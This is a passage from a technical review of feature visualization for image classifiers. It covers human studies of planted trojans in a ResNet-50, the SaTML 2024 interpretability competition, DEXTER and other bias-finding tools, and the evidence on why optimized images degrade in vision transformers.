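| CPPN, logit | 83% | 45% | 62% | 6% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | 71% | 77% | 29% | 10% | 39% |
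| Generator, adjusted weights | 1% | 71% | 42% | 13% | 42% |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 98% | 80% | 51% | 12% | 47% |
| All nine tools together | 88% | 81% | 58% | 8% | 49% |

The Fourier baseline did no better than guessing, but CPPN images for the same logits led to the right answer three times as often. For the smiley emoji, the share of correct answers rose from 12% to 97%. The logit's gradient evidently contains information about the trigger that the Fourier baseline failed to reveal. Both versions came from Lucent, a PyTorch counterpart of Lucid, so these results may reflect the library's settings as much as the two ways of representing an image.

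Some of the inner-unit runs failed completely and produced grey images. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a pattern of several units usually represents a trigger, and that most of the units they visualized had little to do with the trigger. The way they picked the units probably contributed to this. The logit is a weighted sum of these units' activations, so doubling unit i's activation adds wᵢaᵢ to it. A fork detector with a weight of 2 might have an average activation of 0.01 on ordinary photographs and add 0.02. It would rank far below a unit with a weight of 0.3 and an average activation of 0.5, which would add 0.15.

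The two generator methods had the best averages of the individual tools, partly because of their objective. Maximizing the "cicada" logit can just produce a picture of a cicada, whereas a patch has to make the classifier label pictures of other things as cicadas. But plain adversarial patches have the same objective and averaged only 25% on natural features, so the generator must matter too. It tends to produce recognizable things like these triggers.

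The results also address a common worry about learned priors by showing that they can produce faithful images. None of the natural-feature triggers is an ImageNet class, and nothing in the generator itself would link forks to "cicada", so the forks must reflect what the network learned. A learned prior can also mislead. Only 1% of people chose the fork from the images made by the generator with adjusted weights, far below the 12.5% expected by chance with eight options, so those images steered people toward other answers.

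No tool worked for style trojans, even though these are among the most reliable of the 12. People found the natural-feature trojans most often, though these work less than half the time. So how easily people found a trojan seems to have depended more on what its trigger looks like than on how strongly the network responds to it. TABOR's 27% on styles is probably an accident, because its images looked like noise and the team suspects the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others.

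Participants who saw all nine sets of images scored highest on average, but their lead over those who saw images from the best single tool was not statistically significant. With only 12 trojans and a fixed list of answers, small differences between tools mean little. When CLIP replaced the participants, its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any tool.

### SNAFUE's search for real images

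An optimized patch may look like a cat but fool the network through a texture that people overlook, so a photograph of a cat with the same effect is easier to trust. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) uses optimized patches only to help find real images. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes the procedure for a source class and a target class.

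1. A generator makes ten patches that turn photographs of the source class into the target class.
2. The program runs these patches and about 245,000 small natural images through the network and records the activations just before the classifier. (The paper gives a total of 265,457, but the collections it lists add up to 20,000 fewer.)
3. It keeps the 300 natural images whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of any patch. It leaves out images for which the target class is among the network's top ten guesses.
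4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that raise the target's probability most.

Before the third step, the program gives less weight to activations that vary a lot across the ten patches. An activation with mean μ and standard deviation σ gets the weight max(0, 1 − σ/μ), so one with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 gets 0.75. A further weighting is meant to favour the most successful patches but, as described, only removes the least successful one, because cosine similarity does not depend on a vector's length.

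SNAFUE can't show a feature that isn't in its collection of images, and it may miss one that is. When the team added the four patch triggers to the collection, only two reached the final ten. Sometimes the final images also have several things in common. For one pair of dog breeds, the images shared brown animals, eyes, noses and green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered.

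### The 2024 competition

The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, the organizers offered $4,000 for a new method that beat the 49% record and $1,000 for each of four secret natural-feature trojans. They expected methods with strong priors to do well, since people can recognize the triggers.

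Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that the entry by Yun's team set a new record. It improved the generator with adjusted weights and added a term that keeps the patch from resembling the target class. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page ranks FEUD second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. For the secret trojans, the entries made these guesses:

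| Method | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

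Some of the guesses that the competition counts as wrong may still describe how the network behaves. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so both could raise the score of the target class without any trojan. Someone looking for real flaws would want to know about these effects.

TextCAVs tests words instead of generating images. It learns a linear map from CLIP's vectors to the network's activations, which turns a word such as "fork" into a direction v. The sensitivity of a class to that word is v · ∇f, the rate at which the class's logit f rises along v. To find trojans, TextCAVs picks the words to which the trojaned network is more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet network. Yun's team also compared the trojaned network with a clean one, so the two methods that found all four secret triggers both relied on a network without the trojan. A flaw that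 comes from ImageNet itself would probably appear in an ordinary ImageNet network too, and the comparison would hide it.

Prototype Generation is the closest to classic feature visualization. It optimizes pixels directly with very weak penalties, to avoid images that look sensible but don't reflect the network. Maximizing the logit tended to hide the trojan under the ordinary features of the class. Changing the objective to a cosine similarity reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

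FEUD optimizes a patch, has a CLIP-based program describe it, and gives the patch and the description to a diffusion model to redraw. According to Moore and Shriver, the description for the fork trojan mentioned a fork on a plate. For the jaguar style, which makes the classifier answer "vizsla", the description mentioned a dog in the grass, which fits the target class and not the trigger. When the description is wrong, the diffusion model can produce a convincing picture of something other than the trigger.

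Across the benchmark and the competition, at least one method worked for every patch and natural-feature trojan. The style trojans remained unsolved.

A much larger US intelligence research programme, TrojAI, looked for automatic ways to detect trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes trigger inversion, which works backwards from the network to the trigger, as arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models. TABOR uses trigger inversion, yet people learned almost nothing from its images. These results are compatible because a detector only has to establish that a trigger exists, which doesn't require anyone to recognize it.

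### Flaws that nobody planted

Reese and colleagues also found that networks often acquire "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. SNAFUE had found many such flaws in an ordinary ResNet-18. Pasting a cat onto a photograph of an envelope tends to make the network answer "carton", and pasting a young child onto a tandem bicycle makes it answer "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these two errors to biases in the training photographs. Other flaws seem to come from how the network represents images, as when black-and-white birds lead it to answer "killer whale" or red and orange cars lead it to answer "fiddler crab".

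For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they ran SNAFUE with the five classes that the network most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs of classes and 50,000 natural patches. They counted a patch as successful if it raised the share of source photographs labelled as the target by at least 50 percentage points, and 6.9% succeeded. As a control, they cut patches from photographs of the target class itself, and 10.4% of those succeeded. SNAFUE's patches therefore succeeded about two-thirds as often as pieces of the target object, without showing the target.

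SNAFUE was much less successful with unrelated classes. To study how a car's vision system might overlook pedestrians, the team tried to make the network misclassify ten kinds of clothing as ten traffic-related objects. Only one patch in 1,000 succeeded by the same standard, although 54% fooled the network on at least one photograph.

The patches cover about 15% of the picture, so the altered photograph shows two things, while the classifier can give only one label. Classifying an envelope with a cat on it as a carton is still a mistake, but some of the other errors may matter less in practice than the success rates suggest.

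### DEXTER's prompts and written reports

DEXTER describes a classifier's habits in words. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, start from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, completes it. Stable Diffusion turns the sentence into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture. The optimizer can change only one vector, placed in front of the sentence, which influences the words BERT chooses. For a class, it minimizes

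−log n − Σᵢ log sᵢ(yᵢ),

where n is the classifier's probability for the class, yᵢ is the word that has worked best on average in blank i so far, and sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability BERT gives to that word. The second term is there because the gradient from the classifier is very weak by the time it has passed back through the diffusion model.

That term was essential. On 30 ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 assigned 75% of DEXTER's images to the intended class with the term and 12% without it. Images that Stable Diffusion generated from the class name alone reached 65%. DEXTER's advantage over the class name came almost entirely from the 15 classes that the classifier recognizes mainly by incidental features, where DEXTER scored 63% and the class name 43%. For the other 15, the scores were 88% and 86%. DEXTER is therefore most useful when a classifier relies on something other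 than the object. Like other prompt-based methods, it is weaker on inner features that are hard to put into words.

In the Waterbirds dataset, most land birds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Without using any photographs, DEXTER found the words "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for a classifier's land bird class, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for its waterbird class. None of these words names a bird, so the classifier evidently relies on the background. Repairing it did require photographs. The team used the words to sort the training photographs into groups and trained a new classifier to do well on each group. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the same procedure used the true groups.

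The written reports are less convincing. Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties, using data with either too many men in the younger group or a balanced mix of men and women. GPT-4o mini captioned 50 generated pictures per class and wrote a report on possible bias. People who knew which classifiers had the planted bias rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average.

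The report on the younger group in the biased classifier discusses skin tone first, then facial features, and only then a "slight focus" on men. A reader who didn't know which bias was planted might well have concluded that the main problem was skin tone. The caption instructions include ethnicity and age but not gender, which may explain the order. A blind test, in which people guess from the reports which classifier has the planted bias, would measure the reports' value much better.

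The team also checked whether the language model invents visual cues. They took the most prominent cue from each report on the 30 ImageNet classes and added it to a prompt with the class name. The share of pictures that the classifier recognized rose from 65% to 81% on average. It fell for three classes, most clearly for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. This suggests that most cues are relevant to the classifier, but some may have raised the share mainly by helping Stable Diffusion draw the right object. For example, the prompt "a picture of a puck" produced no recognizable hockey pucks, and a cue about ice hockey would make the intended object clearer even if the classifier didn't rely on that cue.

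### Transformers and CLIP

Nearly all of these tests used convolutional networks. The benchmark and the competition use the same ResNet-50, and no published study seems to have repeated the human test with a trojaned vision transformer or CLIP model. Carnemolla and colleagues ran DEXTER on a ViT, an AlexNet and two versions of ResNet-50. It labelled "lion" unbiased in all four and "baseball player" biased in all four, which might point to a problem in ImageNet. There are no known correct answers to check these labels against. The team leaves models that combine images and text to future work.

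*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) went further with CLIP, though without optimizing images. Its agent, a language model with image generation and editing tools, proposes an attribute that the tested model may rely on. It then generates pictures of the same kind of object with and without the attribute, compares the tested model's scores, and revises its explanation if the difference is too small. The agent found that a CLIP ViT recognizes teachers by classroom backgrounds and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The second finding is more worrying because a detector should also find pedestrians away from crosswalks, whereas little besides the classroom identifies someone as a teacher.

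Li and colleagues also built 130 test models with known biases, such as detecting birds more strongly on beaches. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for an attribute, such as the beach, and lowers the score when the attribute is missing. The bias therefore comes from the code that combines the detectors rather than from learned weights, so these models are a poor substitute for a trojaned transformer when testing feature visualization.

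Nobody seems to have tried MACO or VITAL on the trojan benchmark either. MACO maximizes the logit, so it might show a fork, or it might mostly show cicadas. If VITAL's references were clean photographs of cicadas, nothing would by default steer its images toward a fork, even if the cicadas looked realistic.

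## Why the method degrades: the explanations compared

The Fourier baseline didn't help people identify the triggers in the trojaned ResNet-50, a convolutional network of moderate size, so attention and patches can't fully explain why the method does worse on newer models. Three of the proposed explanations are already familiar: the optimized images contain too much high-frequency detail, the narrow components of a transformer hold too many features, and the image that maximizes a unit's activation may not resemble the images that usually activate it. The others are gradients that favour adversarial patterns, the division of the image into patches, objectives that add up activations over many positions, and a few abnormal tokens that appear in many ViTs.

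### Architecture, depth, size and training data

The networks that gave Görgün and colleagues poor baseline images were all trained on ImageNet, as InceptionV1 was, so the method can fail without a larger or different training set. Network size doesn't explain the pattern either. DenseNet121, one of the networks that gave poor images, has only about 8 million parameters, while Fel and colleagues saw no excess of high frequencies in the VGG networks, which have more than 130 million.

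Depth fits the pattern of degradation better. The VGG networks have at most 19 layers with weights and InceptionV1 has 22, while ResNet50 has 50 and DenseNet121 has 121. Fel and colleagues call it common knowledge that deeper networks need more and stronger random transformations. But depth is still only a plausible guess, because the deeper networks also have connections that skip layers, which could also explain the difference.

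The size of the decline is also unclear. The five-network comparison left out InceptionV1, the network on which the recipe is thought to work, so we don't know how often CLIP would recognize images from that network. Some of the apparent decline may come from a stricter test or from the MACO settings used in the baseline.

### Gradients that are not robust

Suppose that near some image a unit's activation is s + 5n, where s measures how much of a dog's ear the image contains and n how much of a certain faint grain, both in the same units of pixel change. Gradient ascent will add five times as much grain as ear. Adversarial training works against this. It solves

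minimize the average of max L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the classification error for photograph x with label y, and ε limits the size of the change. An attacker gains most from the grain, so training lowers its weight. If the weight falls from 5 to 0.2, gradient ascent adds five times as much ear as grain.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, using pairs of ResNet-50s, one trained normally and one adversarially. They maximized single activations in the layer before the classifier, without any penalty or random transformation. The normally trained network produced meaningless patterns that often still resembled the starting image, while the adversarially trained one produced recognizable features. In the latter, a given unit produced the same concept from different starting images,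 and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. The experiment was controlled, since architecture and optimizer were the same within each pair, but the team judged the images by eye.

A second test by Engstrom and colleagues suggests why. They changed one photograph until its activations matched those of another. With the ordinary network, a nearly invisible change was enough. With the adversarially trained network, the activations did not match well until the change was much larger than any used in its training, and by then the image looked like the second photograph.

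Adversarial training seems to help transformers too, but there is less evidence for this. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes images made from random noise by 100 steps of gradient ascent towards a class, again without penalties. Images from an adversarially trained XCiT, a transformer variant, showed a border collie, the rim of a pot with plants in it and, for the class "feather boa", long feathery strands, while those from an ordinary XCiT showed nothing meaningful.

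The same paper takes the small changes that most increase a network's error on a photograph, rescales them into a separate picture, and has three ordinary classifiers label it. If the changes target meaningful parts of the object, its class should still be recognizable. The correct class was among the top five predictions for 40% to 50% of the pictures from the adversarially trained XCiT, 37% to 45% of those from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and less than 1% of those from ordinary versions of either network. However, the outlines of the original photograph are visible in the adversarially trained networks' changes, which may make them easier to classify.

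This comparison is less controlled than the one on ResNet-50. The ordinary XCiT came from a public library, while the adversarially trained one used milder data augmentation and ten times the weight decay of the original XCiT recipe. XCiT also turns patches into tokens with a stack of overlapping convolutions and has additional convolutions in every block, so the result may not carry over to a plain ViT. *CLIPAG* (2023) reports meaningful gradients in an adversarially trained CLIP, which makes it more likely that the effect is general.

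A network can have interpretable gradients and still be easy to fool. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found such gradients in networks trained against very weak attacks. This training gave little protection and kept accuracy close to that of an ordinary network. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes the link between robustness and meaningful gradients as still unclear.

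Adversarial gradients explain why feature visualization needs constraints, but they don't seem to explain why the 2017 constraints stopped working. InceptionV1 was not adversarially trained either, and it also produces noise when the optimizer has no constraints. Newer networks would have to be more vulnerable to adversarial changes than InceptionV1, and ordinary ViTs don't look especially vulnerable. According to earlier work that *A Light Recipe* cites, ViTs resist very small changes better than convolutional networks do, and both kinds fail completely against somewhat larger ones.

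*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) attributes ViTs' greater robustness to the fact that they learn fewer high-frequency features, which fits the results of Ghiasi and colleagues. But a network that makes little use of the high-frequency detail in photographs can still respond strongly to high-frequency patterns that don't occur in photographs.

### The patch grid

A plain ViT multiplies the pixels of every patch by the same matrix E. If g is the gradient with respect to a patch's token, the gradient for the patch's pixels is

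Eᵀg.

All patches share the embedding matrix E. If E gives little weight to pixels near the edge of a patch, the optimizer will change those pixels slowly in every patch, and a regular grid will appear. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) found this pattern in gradients summed over many photographs. The sums were larger at the centres of patches than at their edges, which the paper attributes to the shared matrix.

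Seams can also appear at patch boundaries. Neighbouring pixels on either side of a boundary belong to different tokens, so the first operation does not push their values to match. In most convolutional networks, the filters overlap, so neighbouring pixels receive similar gradients. *DRAG* (2025), which reconstructs private photographs from a ViT's activations, notes that optimizing pixels directly often leaves visible artifacts at these boundaries, and adds a penalty to smooth them out.

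Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, measured a related effect. They optimized a 16 by 16 pixel square to make a classifier fail, then compared placing it exactly on a token with placing it where it overlapped four tokens equally. On an ordinary DeiT-S, a small plain ViT, squares aligned with the token grid caused much higher error. Alignment made little difference on ResNet-50 and XCiT-S. It also made little difference on an adversarially trained DeiT-S, so training seems able to remove much of the grid's influence without changing the patches, and the grid and the adversarial gradients may not be separate causes.

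Random shifts should also remove most of the patch-grid pattern. If the image moves by a random amount, up to a full patch width, between steps, each pixel is sometimes at the centre of a patch and sometimes at the edge, so the differences between those positions average out. The 2017 recipe and the method of Ghiasi and colleagues both include shifts large enough for 16-pixel patches. The grid is therefore a good explanation for checkerboards in runs without shifts, but not for noise that remains when shifts are used.

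Patch size may matter in another way. In tests by Görgün and colleagues, the baseline did clearly better on ViT-L/32 than on ViT-L/16, which has smaller patches but the same depth and width and almost the same number of parameters. The intended class was among CLIP's top five predictions for 28% of the images from ViT-L/32 and 5% of those from ViT-L/16. With MACO, the figures were 37% and 11%. Depth and size can't explain these gaps, but differences in how the two networks were trained might.

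The shapes of the matrices suggest a possible reason. A 32-pixel patch has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and ViT-L maps them to a token with 1,024 entries. For a fixed grid position, the gradient Eᵀg can therefore contain at most a third of the independent patterns possible in the patch. A 16-pixel patch has 768 values, so its gradient can contain any pattern. If training leaves mostly smooth patterns in the larger patches, ViT-L/32 would pass less grain to the optimizer. Computing the spectrum of each model's matrix would test this.

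### Objectives that add up positions

Fixing the spectrum made the images easier for CLIP to recognize but left the repetition, so high frequencies can't be the only problem. Summing an activation over all patches, as researchers usually do for inner units of a ViT, rewards repetition directly. For class logits in many convolutional networks, such a sum is built in. ResNet50 averages each channel over all P positions before the classifier, which makes the logit

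Σ꜀ w꜀ (1/P) Σₚ a꜀ₚ,

where a꜀ₚ is the value of channel c at position p and w꜀ is its weight. A second copy of a dog's face adds as much as the first did. The incentive is probably similar in a ViT, whose last block acts much like average pooling.

The web page *Transformer and Mixer Features* compares images for one neuron across all patches with images for the same kind of target in a single patch, which removes the sum. It does this on a ViT-B/32 and a ViT-L/16. In the single-patch images, the pattern stays mostly within the region of the chosen patch. This agrees with the activation maps of Ghiasi and colleagues, which also stayed local before the last block. In an MLP-Mixer, which exchanges information between patches without attention, a single-patch target often changes the entire image by the fourth block.

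These are selected images without measurements, but the change of objective is simple and the result is easy to see. In ViTs, much of the repetition in images of inner features comes from the researcher's choice of objective. That choice doesn't explain why the repeated motif is hard to read. InceptionV1 also averages over positions before its classifier, but people could often recognize the motifs repeated in its images.

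### High-norm tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model have roughly ten times the usual norm (the length of the token's vector). These tokens mostly appear in uniform parts of the background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours. They carry less information than normal tokens about their own patch and more about the whole image. A linear classifier identified a token's position in the image 42% of the time from normal tokens and 23% from high-norm ones. When a classifier had to name the type of an aircraft from a single token, it was right 17% of the time with a normal token and 79% with a high-norm one.

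Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information. To give it somewhere else to do this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. When they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT-III with and without registers, the high-norm patches disappeared from the versions with registers. This controlled comparison shows how registers affect the patches, but the storage explanation is an interpretation. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) offers a different one, in which ViTs use background patches as a shortcut for representing what the whole image shows.

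Whether high-norm tokens appear depends on more than model size. In DINOv2, they appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training. But Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in small DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models. The base-size OpenCLIP model had at least as many as a much larger version.

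These tokens could plausibly harm optimized images. The CLS token attends heavily to them, so in an image of 196 patches, much of the gradient for a class logit might pass through about four. ViTs also normalize each token's vector before every stage. The gradient that returns through this step is inversely proportional to the vector's norm, so a token with ten times the norm passes back about a tenth as much. Some regions of the image might then receive little useful gradient.

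No published study seems to have tested whether high-norm tokens degrade feature visualizations, although the test would be easy. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced these tokens in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten feed-forward neurons. They copied these neurons' highest activations to an added empty token and set them to zero elsewhere, which moved the high norms out of the image tokens. The model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. A researcher could run the same visualizations before and after this edit, with identical weights. This would be a cleaner comparison than training a second model with registers, because *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) found that trained registers and high-norm patches play different roles in DINOv2.

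The neurons that Jiang and colleagues identified also make poor targets for feature visualization. They seem to control where the network stores information, regardless of what the image shows, so even a perfect optimizer might find no meaningful picture for them.

Position codes may cause a related problem. *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024) found that the artifacts in DINOv2's features for a photograph of a cat closely resembled its features for a blank input, in both small and large models. *ElasticDino* (2026) points out that position codes are the only input that varies across a region of constant colour. An optimization that starts from faint noise around grey starts with an image close to constant colour, so its first steps may follow a pattern that depends more on position than on the unit. Shifting the image by one patch would do little to average out a pattern that spans many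 patches.

### The causes side by side

The last column separates controlled experiments from interpretations.

| Proposed cause | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess high frequencies | A natural spectrum makes images readable | With the same crops and noise, CLIP recognizes more MACO images than baseline images | Most MACO images remain unrecognized, and motifs still repeat | Near-controlled comparison; depth as the origin is an interpretation |
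| Crowded components | Wider layers give clearer images | Feed-forward neurons look better than keys and queries | Arbitrary axes predict the same difference | Interpretation |
| Unrepresentative maxima | Sampling gives clearer images than maximizing | Raters preferred sampled images at equal activation | The sampler added a diffusion model; the problem also applies to InceptionV1 | Proof for idealized cases; the link to real runs is an interpretation |
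| Adversarial gradients | Adversarial training gives clearer images | Paired ResNet-50s; XCiT | Ordinary ViTs aren't clearly more vulnerable than older networks | Controlled on ResNet-50; weaker comparison on XCiT |
| Patch grid | Grids and seams appear, and fade with random shifts | Summed gradients show the grid | ResNet50 and DenseNet121 fail without patches | Measured in gradients; the effect on readability is an interpretation |
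| Summed objectives | Single-position targets don't repeat | Single-patch images stay local | InceptionV1's logits are sums too | Same-network comparison, judged by eye |
| High-norm tokens | Moving them out of the image helps | None yet for optimized images | Convolutional networks fail without tokens | Controlled for the tokens; the link to optimized images is untested |

Several of these causes could operate at once, and some affect only certain targets. For example, crowding in keys and queries can't directly explain a bad image for a class logit.

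### An experiment with four matched networks

The patch grid and the adversarial gradients are the easiest pair of explanations to separate, because Croce and Hein have already trained suitable networks. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step into a ConvNeXt, and one step replaced only the first layer with a "patchified" one, which cuts the image into patches that don't overlap. They trained each version normally and then adversarially. After adversarial training, the standard and patchified versions classified 60.7% and 61.4% of ordinary photographs correctly, so the difference in accuracy would hardly affect a comparison of their optimized images. Croce and Hein were studying resistance to attacks and did not make optimized images.

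The experiment would use both versions before and after adversarial training, four networks in all. To rule out an effect of extra training, the ordinary networks would continue their usual training for as many epochs as the adversarial training lasts. A researcher would then optimize images for the same classes on all four networks, once with random shifts and once without, and ask people who don't know which network each image came from to name what they see.

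If the patch grid is a major cause, the patchified network should give worse images than the standard one after ordinary training, and shifts should narrow the gap. If adversarial gradients matter more, both adversarially trained networks should do much better than both ordinarily trained ones, whatever their first layer. The results on DeiT-S suggest a third possibility, that patches do harm only in ordinarily trained networks. Running the same recipe on InceptionV1 would provide the missing reference score.

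The patches in this ResNet are much smaller than a ViT's, so the design also needs a comparable model with attention, such as a DeiT-S. One version would use the usual 16-pixel patches, and another would make its tokens with overlapping convolutions, as XCiT does. Comparing the two would also show whether the clear images from the adversarially trained XCiT depended on those convolutions.
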